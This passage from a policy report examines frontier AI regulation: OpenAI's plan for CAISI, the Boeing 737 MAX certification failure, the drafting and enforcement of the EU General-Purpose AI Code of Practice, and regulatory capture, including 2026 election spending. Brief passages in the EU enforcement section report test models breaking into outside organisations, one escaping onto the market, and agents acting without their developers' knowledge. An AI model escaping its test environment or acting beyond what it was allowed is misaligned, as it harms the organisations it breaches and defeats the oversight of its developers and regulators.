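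None of this proves that either body could write a good standard. Finding a weakness in one model's safeguards is a different job from deciding in advance how strong every developer's safeguards must be. HM Treasury expects the institute to use some of its new funding to develop technical standards, which would bring it closer to the second job.

### OpenAI's plan for CAISI

In its blueprint, published on 2 June 2026, OpenAI asks Congress to turn the requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, override state laws on the same risks, and make CAISI a permanent body with more money and faster hiring. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release.

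Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would recommend safeguards but couldn't "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants CAISI, a civilian body, to do this work, whereas Trump's executive order of the same week assigned risk evaluation to the National Security Agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

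Two weeks later, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, went through the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She argues that it looks like a list of duties but is really a sequence, in which the most important duties can't start until somebody has done years of technical work. Some of the missing pieces are:

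- a way to measure recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of AI, which OpenAI thinks may be the defining safety problem of the coming decade;
- a way to measure the risk that people lose control of a model;
- agreed methods even for the more familiar cyber and weapons risks;
- a definition of "severe risk", which the rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on;
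- enough qualified private assessors.

Agreeing on definitions alone can take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and Khan notes that officials still hadn't settled which incidents count. She worries most that Congress could override state laws straight away while CAISI took years to develop its methods, leaving no working standard in between.

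OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the measurements of self-improvement with developers, academics, security agencies and foreign partners, and that developers also supply measurements of their own. Khan calls this "the most durable point of leverage in the whole framework", because whoever defines the measurement also decides what counts as dangerous. In terms of the model, the developer would write much of the rule and officials would approve it, so the public would get the developer's bias without a floor chosen by officials.

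Khan accepts that some help from industry is unavoidable, since much of the expertise is inside the companies. She would have CAISI publish its methods, get independent experts to validate them, and keep the final say over the text. The European Union has already involved developers in drafting detailed rules, for its Code of Practice. Officials who depend on companies for information may come to see problems the way the companies do, which is one route to regulatory capture.

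Khan also asks why OpenAI would rely on private assessors at all. Governments usually license private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but she counts only about five frontier developers. If each released four major models a year, CAISI would have twenty to examine. A budget of $100 million would allow $5 million for each model, compared with $500,000 under its current budget. She thinks running the tests is fairly cheap and most of the money would go to experts and secure computers for classified work.

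OpenAI's proposed deadline would weaken the system when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission to release. OpenAI reasonably worries that, without a deadline, an underfunded agency could hold up useful products for months, but an extension with a firm end date would address most of that. The clearances and data-sharing arrangements may be harder to fix. Other agencies hold the intelligence that makes government testing valuable, and Khan finds that CAISI doesn't yet have usable channels for getting it.

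Even good tests can lose their value once a release depends on them. Tabassi warns that developers then start training their models to pass the tests, which costs less than making the models safe. A developer that knows the threshold can also test privately and submit the model only when it is sure to pass. And the public takes an official announcement that a model has passed to mean that it is safe.

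### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows how a regulator can lose track of what it has delegated. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety standards for American aircraft, but it lets employees paid by the manufacturer do much of the work of checking new designs against them on its behalf. Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

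Boeing had added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the pilots couldn't recover.

The Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) found that the FAA had delegated about a third of the certification plans to Boeing early in the programme and nearly nine in ten by late 2016. Boeing first presented the MCAS software as a minor feature that would operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they didn't.

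*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Transportation Committee's final report, found that Boeing had withheld important information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's software activated by mistake, and he considered the outcome catastrophic. The certification assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing didn't share the test result with the FAA.

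Boeing's classification of the danger mattered just as much. FAA standards don't allow a single fault to cause a failure that the manufacturer has classed as "catastrophic". Boeing classed a false activation in normal flight as "major", two steps lower, so that rule didn't apply. The FAA had set a reasonable minimum standard, but Boeing could decide whether its design had to meet it. A frontier developer that chooses its own test for an official threshold would be in a similar position.

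The House committee cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39 percent of the people doing the FAA's work inside Boeing reported undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had roughly 45 people to supervise about 1,500. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of American and foreign experts, concluded that the FAA didn't know enough about MCAS to assess it independently.

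More knowledge alone would not have been enough, though. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

Delegation can work. The FAA and its predecessors have used it for most of the history of American aviation, and flying became extremely safe over that time. In December 2020, Congress kept the system but tightened it. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and check certain assumptions about pilots before it delegates work on critical features. The FAA could also draw on decades of crash investigations and settled engineering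 tests when it chose what to delegate, while CAISI would have neither.

### Using what developers know without letting them decide

Officials can get a good deal of a developer's knowledge while keeping the decision for themselves. Several of these methods would have helped at Boeing, and most could work together:

1. Officials can require the records of every test, including the ones a developer abandoned, and fine it for leaving any out. A full log of the hypothetical company's simulated break-ins would have revealed the short time limit. The public version could leave out sensitive details if officials received a complete copy.
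2. Developers can draft the technical parts of a standard while a public body publishes the drafts, explains its changes and approves the final text.
3. Officials can keep part of each test secret and change it regularly, so that developers can't train a model to pass it.
4. Government testers can work inside the company during training, when staff are still arguing about what a strange result means. They would need a right to see internal reports, and a way to pass on concerns without the company's permission.
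5. An agency can hire engineers from developers for a year or two, bar them from cases involving their former employer, and make them wait before they return to the industry.
6. Officials can ask people who want different things. Rival developers may all prefer a lax threshold, but a bank's security team or an insurer that pays for cyberattacks would probably want a strict one. Where they agree with the developers about a technical fact, it is more likely to be true.
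7. Officials can set a minimum, decide how to measure it, and let each developer choose how to exceed it.

All of these methods require officials who can understand what they receive. An agency can't use a log of several thousand simulated break-ins if nobody is free to read it, and noticing that a time limit is too short takes some hacking experience. A small government team could read one model's failures, but CAISI would struggle to do this for twenty models a year on its current budget.

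## What happened when the European Union wrote rules with developers at the table

The European Union has tried to use developers' knowledge while leaving the final decision to public officials. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the AI Act's duties on frontier models. Independent experts wrote the code and discussed drafts with developers in separate workshops, and public officials approved the result. No other government has gone as far in writing detailed frontier safety rules with developers' help.

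### How the Code fits into the AI Act

The AI Act states developers' duties only in broad terms, and the Code's safety and security chapter fills in much of the detail. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show compliance in some other way. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that following the Code isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Officials can therefore still find a signatory in breach of the Act.

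The Code is a stopgap under the Act. Europe's standards bodies may eventually write a technical standard for the same duties. The law would then presume that a developer following the standard met the duties it covered, which is better protection than the Code offers.

### Nine months of drafting

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Nine were responsible for the safety chapter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Another was Markus Anderljung, who had argued in a 2023 paper that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough.

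More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They included developers, small companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text to 10 July 2025. Participants could comment at working-group meetings or in writing within the following two weeks.

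The European Commission also invited developers, whom it called the "main addressees" of the Code, to dedicated workshops with the chairs.

### How two rules changed between drafts

The first draft listed six systemic risks:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

By the third draft, automated research and discrimination were no longer on the compulsory list. Campaign groups wanted stronger protection for fundamental rights, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained that the drafters were narrowing the law.

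The final text partly answers them. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes the four remaining risks as non-negotiable. But a developer must also look for other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights, though it can still conclude that its model poses none of them.

Companies had lobbied for a narrower Code, but the drafters also had a legal reason to shorten the list. The Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced models, and even a fairly weak model can discriminate when it sorts job applications. That reason is weaker for automated AI research, which depends on advanced capabilities.

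The rule on outside testing changed more subtly. The third draft required independent experts to assess a model's systemic risks before release, with some exceptions. Industry groups called this burdensome. The final text still requires outsiders to evaluate the model, but leaves the developer to judge the overall risk.

The final text also lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few evaluators exist. Developers therefore got a narrower rule than the one in the third draft, but they did not get compulsory outside testing removed.

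### Complaints of privileged access and of overreach

After an investigation, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). The groups found that civil society's input was often limited to emoji reactions on an online platform, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* says that leading American companies also had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. In June 2025 the two campaign groups complained about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

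Some members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint. They wrote that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament hadn't been consulted on significant changes, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

Industry complained that the Code went too far. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential lobbying paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". IAPP reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said even the final version was too prescriptive and went beyond the Act.

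The charge that the code overreaches looks weak for most of its safety chapter. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the chapter's measures with companies' own documents and found precedents for most of them. Companies still have to spend money when a voluntary practice becomes an expected one, especially if they had never adopted it.

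The complaint about access has better support, because the Commission described the separate workshops. It is harder to show how much the workshops changed the text. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Code as "co-designed" by AI stakeholders. That doesn't address the objection that some stakeholders had more influence than others. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs wrote that they had made "difficult trade-offs" under legal constraints but still considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

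Publishing every company's requests, along with the drafters' reasons for accepting or refusing them, would have settled much of this and let outside experts challenge technical claims that developers made in private.

### What developers still decide

The Code requires developers to make more of their decisions in advance and justify them to officials, but it leaves many of those decisions to the developers. The table combines the Act and the final safety chapter.

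| Decision | What the rules require | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the standard covers | The Act presumes that models above 10^25 operations are covered; the Commission can add others | Whether to sign the Code |
| Acceptable risk | Written, justified criteria and a safety margin | The criteria and the size of the margin |
| Thresholds | Measurable risk tiers based on capabilities | Where each tier begins |
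| Tests | State-of-the-art methods and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | The particular tests and the evaluators |
| Safeguards | Adequate protection against misuse, loss of control and theft | Most of the methods, unless the Commission demands more |
| Judge of compliance | The AI Office, which receives the framework and a report on each model | The first assessment |
| Penalties and power to stop a release | The Commission can fine, restrict or recall | Whether to release, unless the Commission intervenes |

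AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the risk tiers as an improvement because companies have to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable. This leaves them less room to make that decision when a release is close.

The requirement to be "state-of-the-art" also limits developers. METR (2025) quotes the Code's definition, which refers to the forefront of research and technology "that goes beyond best practice", so a company can't defend a poor test by showing that its rivals use the same one. But officials need to know where the forefront is before they can enforce the requirement.

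If the hypothetical developer in the earlier sections had signed the Code and wanted to sell its model in Europe, it would face two requirements that California's SB 53 does not impose. Its tests would have to draw out what the model can really do, so the short time limit that kept the score at 46 percent instead of 64 would probably break the Code's rules. The company would also have to leave a margin below its 50 percent threshold to allow for uncertainty.

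The company would still choose the size of the margin, and a margin of 3 points would be enough for a score of 46 to pass. If it raised the threshold to 60, it would have to record its reasons in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The Office could object, but the company wouldn't need its approval to release the model.

Unlike SB 53, the Code also counts a model's help to human attackers as a cyber risk, so the company couldn't ignore that danger just because a person directs the attack.

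### Who signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. The AI Office chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the Code, so developers can still talk to the officials who interpret it.

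xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to prove in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Its safety framework later received the lowest grade of any leading American developer's in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, so a signature is weak evidence of good practice.

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai aren't on the list of signatories either. Companies that don't sign must still follow the Act if they offer covered models in Europe. A developer can therefore reject the Code's methods but not the Act's duties, which makes refusal much less useful than it was with the voluntary promises in the United States.

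### How long the rules took

The experts finished the Code in nine months, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. It helped that the Act let the Commission write common rules itself if the Code wasn't ready by August 2025, because developers then couldn't expect to escape regulation by stalling.

Europe's standards bodies have taken far longer over a different part of the Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. They missed their April 2025 deadline and revised their plans in late 2025, aiming for the end of 2026.

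| Stage | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 months |
| Drafting the Code | About October 2024 | July 2025 | 9 months |
| Waiting for enforcement powers after the duties began | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Writing high-risk standards | May 2023 | End of 2026, on the revised plan | About 43 months |

An amending package, the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's main high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU delayed the rules largely because the standards were late and companies wouldn't have them to follow in time.

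The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standards, which cover many kinds of product and must be agreed by committees with members from many countries. The Code's chairs could settle a disputed sentence themselves. The Code also leaves many hard choices to developers, and specifying every threshold would have taken longer.

The EU's experience suggests that officials can produce detailed rules fairly quickly if they give a small group of experts a deadline and the power to settle disputes. Passing the AI Act and waiting for its powers to begin took up most of the five years between the Commission's proposal and the start of enforcement.

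In July 2025 the chairs cited OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples of the most advanced models. By the time enforcement began, newer models had broken into outside organisations during tests. The Code could still apply to them because it prescribes a process for managing risks instead of a test for a particular model.

Some parts of the code may become outdated sooner. The chairs assumed that its safety rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, but they also warned, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. The chairs wanted the Commission to update that threshold and to review the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases.

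### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

Before August, the Commission's legal powers hadn't started, so it depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cyber model in May 2026, but that Anthropic hadn't given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings. The British AI Security Institute, which has no power to regulate anyone, had already tested Mythos, having gained access through technical skill and trust.

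The AI Office added 38 staff for enforcement, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. The chairs had wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit alone. The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

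In late August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. Incorrect or misleading answers can lead to fines. In October Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies among the recipients, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

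Companies answered, but the Commission still didn't have a full picture of the summer's break-ins. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe and which models had caused them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report incidents can't help much when the developer hasn't noticed them.

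The Commission may also face a dispute over its authority. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which may include the test behind the Hugging Face break-in. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the Act doesn't apply during testing but argues that it does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If a court disagreed, the Act wouldn't cover such break-ins. Signatories to the Code are expected to manage risks during development too, but the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act.

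Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in October that the Commission hadn't found a breach or imposed a penalty. In November Virkkunen still described a formal investigation as a possible next step. The Commission had held its powers for only three months, and nobody yet knows whether it would use its power to recall a leading model.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that urges European leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. Its signatories, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want officials to be able to check claims about test results and computing power for themselves.

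In September the Commission said that it was preparing secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until it can use them, it has to judge most developers' tests from the developers' own reports and the work of evaluators the developers chose.

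## Regulatory capture: how firms bend rules, and in which direction

Companies that met the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice in separate workshops got some of the changes they wanted. Critics call this regulatory capture, which means bending rules or regulators towards the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public's. The same charge comes up in nearly every American dispute over frontier AI, often from both sides. Opponents of licensing say OpenAI and Anthropic want strict rules to shut out smaller rivals, while supporters of regulation say much of the industry wants rules too weak to change anything.

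### What counts as evidence of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form in 1971. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, quote his thesis that regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Companies can't coerce people as a government can, so they try to get the government to use that power for them, in ways such as granting a subsidy, limiting new competitors, restricting substitute products or fixing prices. Stigler thought firms usually preferred limits on new competitors over a subsidy, because new competitors would claim a share of the subsidy.

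Firms can win even when the public has more at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of ten developers $100 million and save each of 330 million Americans $10. The public would gain $3.3 billion and the developers would lose $1 billion. But a developer will pay lobbyists $5 million to avoid losing $100 million, while hardly anyone will take an afternoon to write to Congress over $10.

Stigler's own evidence was thin. He found that American states with shorter railway hauls set stricter weight limits for trucks, which he took as a sign that railways were using the law against a competitor. But states with long hauls may have had fewer people, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. Events also went against the strongest version of his theory in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the government deregulated airlines and trucking, and new environmental rules took effect despite industry's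 opposition.

Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed the research that followed. By then, economists had modelled several ways to influence a regulator, including job offers, selective information and threats. But Dal Bó concluded that evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "is scarce". Moss and Carpenter later quoted this verdict in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* and thought it still broadly correct.

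Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should:

- explain what the public interest required, in terms that other people can challenge;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and pushed effectively enough to have caused an appreciable part of it.

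Showing that a firm had a motive to influence a rule, or that it benefited from one, isn't enough to prove regulatory capture. In 1927, for instance, the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasters. Existing stations benefited because they faced less competition, and scholars came to treat the decision as a classic case of capture. But David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had improperly influenced it. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, partly because it kept costs down.

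This standard may be too demanding. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that Carpenter and Moss themselves admit that probably no case meets it without controversy. Influence often leaves few records, and people disagree about what the public interest is. A historian who accuses an agency of capture should still have to prove it, but someone designing a new agency can guard against capture without proving that it has happened.

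### Rules that are too weak and rules that are too strict

Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for influence that weakens rules or their enforcement. Stigler mostly worried about the opposite, rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think pressure to weaken rules is probably much more common today, because health, safety and environmental rules impose costs on whole industries.

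In the economic model from the section on government standards, society's total cost is $91 million with no rule and $75 million with the best rule, a safety level of 0.5. If lobbying weakens the rule to 0.3, the cost rises to $79 million, so the public still gets $12 million of the possible $16 million benefit. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, because the weakened rule is still better than none.

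Suppose a rich developer persuades officials to require 0.95, knowing that a smaller rival can't afford it. The total cost is about $95 million, not counting the higher prices customers pay after the rival closes. The public would be better off with no rule, which makes this strong capture.

A weakened rule can also be worse than no new rule if it replaces a better one. Carpenter and Moss give the example of federal banking regulators, who in the 1990s and early 2000s stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks. If Congress replaced a state rule of 0.5 with a federal rule of 0.3, it could truthfully say it had regulated AI, but the public would lose $4 million.

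### Interviews with AI policy experts

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is based on 17 expert interviews about how companies influence American AI policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with American civil society groups or funders, and four with European or British policy experts. The researchers showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI.

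| Channel | Interviews that named it as important, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda: shaping which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling information: withholding facts or choosing flattering ones | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
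| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Most of the experts feared weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Most didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had.

The sample wasn't random, and it included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The experts also disagreed about the purpose of regulation, naming 14 different goals, so two of them could disagree about whether the same law was captured.

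Some of the experts' answers are now out of date. In early 2024, none of those interviewed thought that companies were trying to shape the institutions that would regulate them. Since then, Google and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have each proposed a new oversight body. The experts also ranked donations low as a means of influence, but AI companies and their backers went on to spend heavily on the 2026 elections.

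### How influence works in practice

One expert told Wei and colleagues that announcements like Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments effectively set the agenda for regulation. California later made safety frameworks compulsory but let developers still choose the thresholds, which looks like successful agenda-setting. But lawmakers may also have copied the frameworks because nobody had tried anything else. Wei and colleagues also stress that self-regulation is often beneficial.

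Companies can also shift a debate to technical details, where they have the advantage. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. In the running example, officials might spend months discussing which simulated networks the model should attack and never ask whether 50 percent is an acceptable threshold.

Companies control information mainly by withholding it. OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, even though other developers were still releasing such details. Companies also choose which examples to present, so a legislator may hear a great deal about a model that helps doctors and very little about the tests it failed. Trade secrets and security can justify withholding some information, but officials can't easily tell when they do.

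Lobbying is the most visible channel. According to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. Trade associations also present positions as the consensus of the industry, although their largest members may have decided them. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

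Universities depend on AI companies for money and computing power. At a leading conference on fairness in AI, a researcher asked a small group of strong critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. A company can offer funding, advisory posts or computing power to academics who already agree with it, so it doesn't need to change anyone's mind. Even if each of these academics is honest, officials will hear more from the company's side.

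Hiring works in a similar way. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. The timing suggests the hire may have helped, but Microsoft was also one of the largest companies in the field. The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in 2024, and several expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret. Companies also help pay for some technical advisers in Congress. The former staffer thought these advisers made offices less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation, which could be because the companies had influence or because the offices were better informed.

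### Three laws that companies tried to change

OpenAI argued in a 2022 white paper that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system under the EU's draft AI Act. Industry also pushed for a broad exemption for open-source models and for a higher compute threshold, which would have covered fewer models. Cédric O, a former French minister known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the French developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. Companies accounted for 77 percent of top European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues.

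The companies clearly acted deliberately, but they won only part of what they wanted, so this is at most weak capture. The final Act has binding duties for the most capable models, and its open-source exemption doesn't remove those duties.

California's SB 1047 is a stronger case. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, undergo yearly compliance audits, and be able to shut down the models they controlled. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August 2024 legislators dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it.

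Both houses passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also reserves its main duties for the largest developers but leaves out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. This suggests coverage wasn't his only concern. Some academics, startup founders and Democratic members of Congress had also opposed SB 1047, so it is hard to tell how much the large companies' lobbying contributed to the veto.

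New York's RAISE Act was weakened more before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version omits this ban and has much lower penalties. These changes moved the law towards what the industry wanted, but the governor also had an ordinary reason to match California's law, because companies would then face similar rules in both states.

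### Election spending in 2026

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. AI developers, executives and investors also gave more than $180 million to industry-linked political groups ahead of the November elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some of these groups were super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and others don't disclose their donors.

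Most of the money went to two networks that disagree about regulation.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Largest backers | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife; the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave about half |
| Stated aim | A single national approach to AI regulation | More government oversight |

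The totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which reviewed Federal Election Commission records. Both companies say the groups are independent of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Anthropic also barred the nonprofit it funds from spending Anthropic's gifts on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). That condition may not limit election spending much, because a group can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its remaining donations on elections.

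Leading the Future supports politicians in both parties. Its nonprofit arm opposes state rules, yet by the spring the group's three largest beneficiaries were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the group's strategy was to run advertisements about jobs or immigration that might not mention AI. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state races.

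The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who lost his primary for Congress. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (42 percent) to support or oppose Bores. A single primary can't show that the money decided the result, but other legislators could easily conclude that sponsoring an AI safety bill is dangerous. If some of them quietly drop their bills for that reason, the spending will have worked, but there will be no evidence of it.

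The networks then pulled back. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Public attention can therefore limit the influence of political spending. But the public paid more attention to data centres and jobs than to the wording of safety frameworks, and companies may find it easier to influence a technical rule that voters never hear about.

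Having money on both sides is better than having it on one, because each network has a reason to challenge the other's claims. But the main funder of each network is an AI company or its backers. A voter who wanted stricter rules than Anthropic does would have had no comparable network to support.

### Whether large developers want rules that shut out rivals

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, competitors including Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, have pushed back against the leading companies' proposals. The usual argument is that a large developer can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and tests over billions of dollars in revenue, while a new company can't. Large developers can also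 propose their existing practices as the standard, so only their rivals have to change.

Open-weight developers also worry about rules they can't comply with. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users or withdraw the model, so a rule that required either would in effect ban the most capable open-weight models. Companies that sell access to closed models would gain, since they'd no longer compete with free ones. This is close to Stigler's example of firms that use the law against a substitute product. But a developer's inability to withdraw a dangerous model is also a safety problem, so a strict rule could serve the public as well as the closed developers.

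The people who make this accusation have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some claims of capture, including statements by LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups and opposes most AI regulation.

The thresholds in actual laws and proposals are a better test, for example when applied to a new company with $50 million in annual revenue that has trained one model with slightly more than 10^26 operations.

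| Law or proposal | What the new company would face |
|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Only the lighter duties, because its revenue is below $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act | No verifier, because its revenue over three years is below $5 billion |
| Anthropic's framework | Exempt, unless it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Google's proposed industry body | Probably covered, because the first test is compute |
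| EU AI Act | Covered, because the presumption depends only on compute |

The state laws, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal all put most of the burden on incumbents, which is the opposite of what regulatory capture would be expected to produce. The accusation of capture is more plausible against rules that depend on compute alone.

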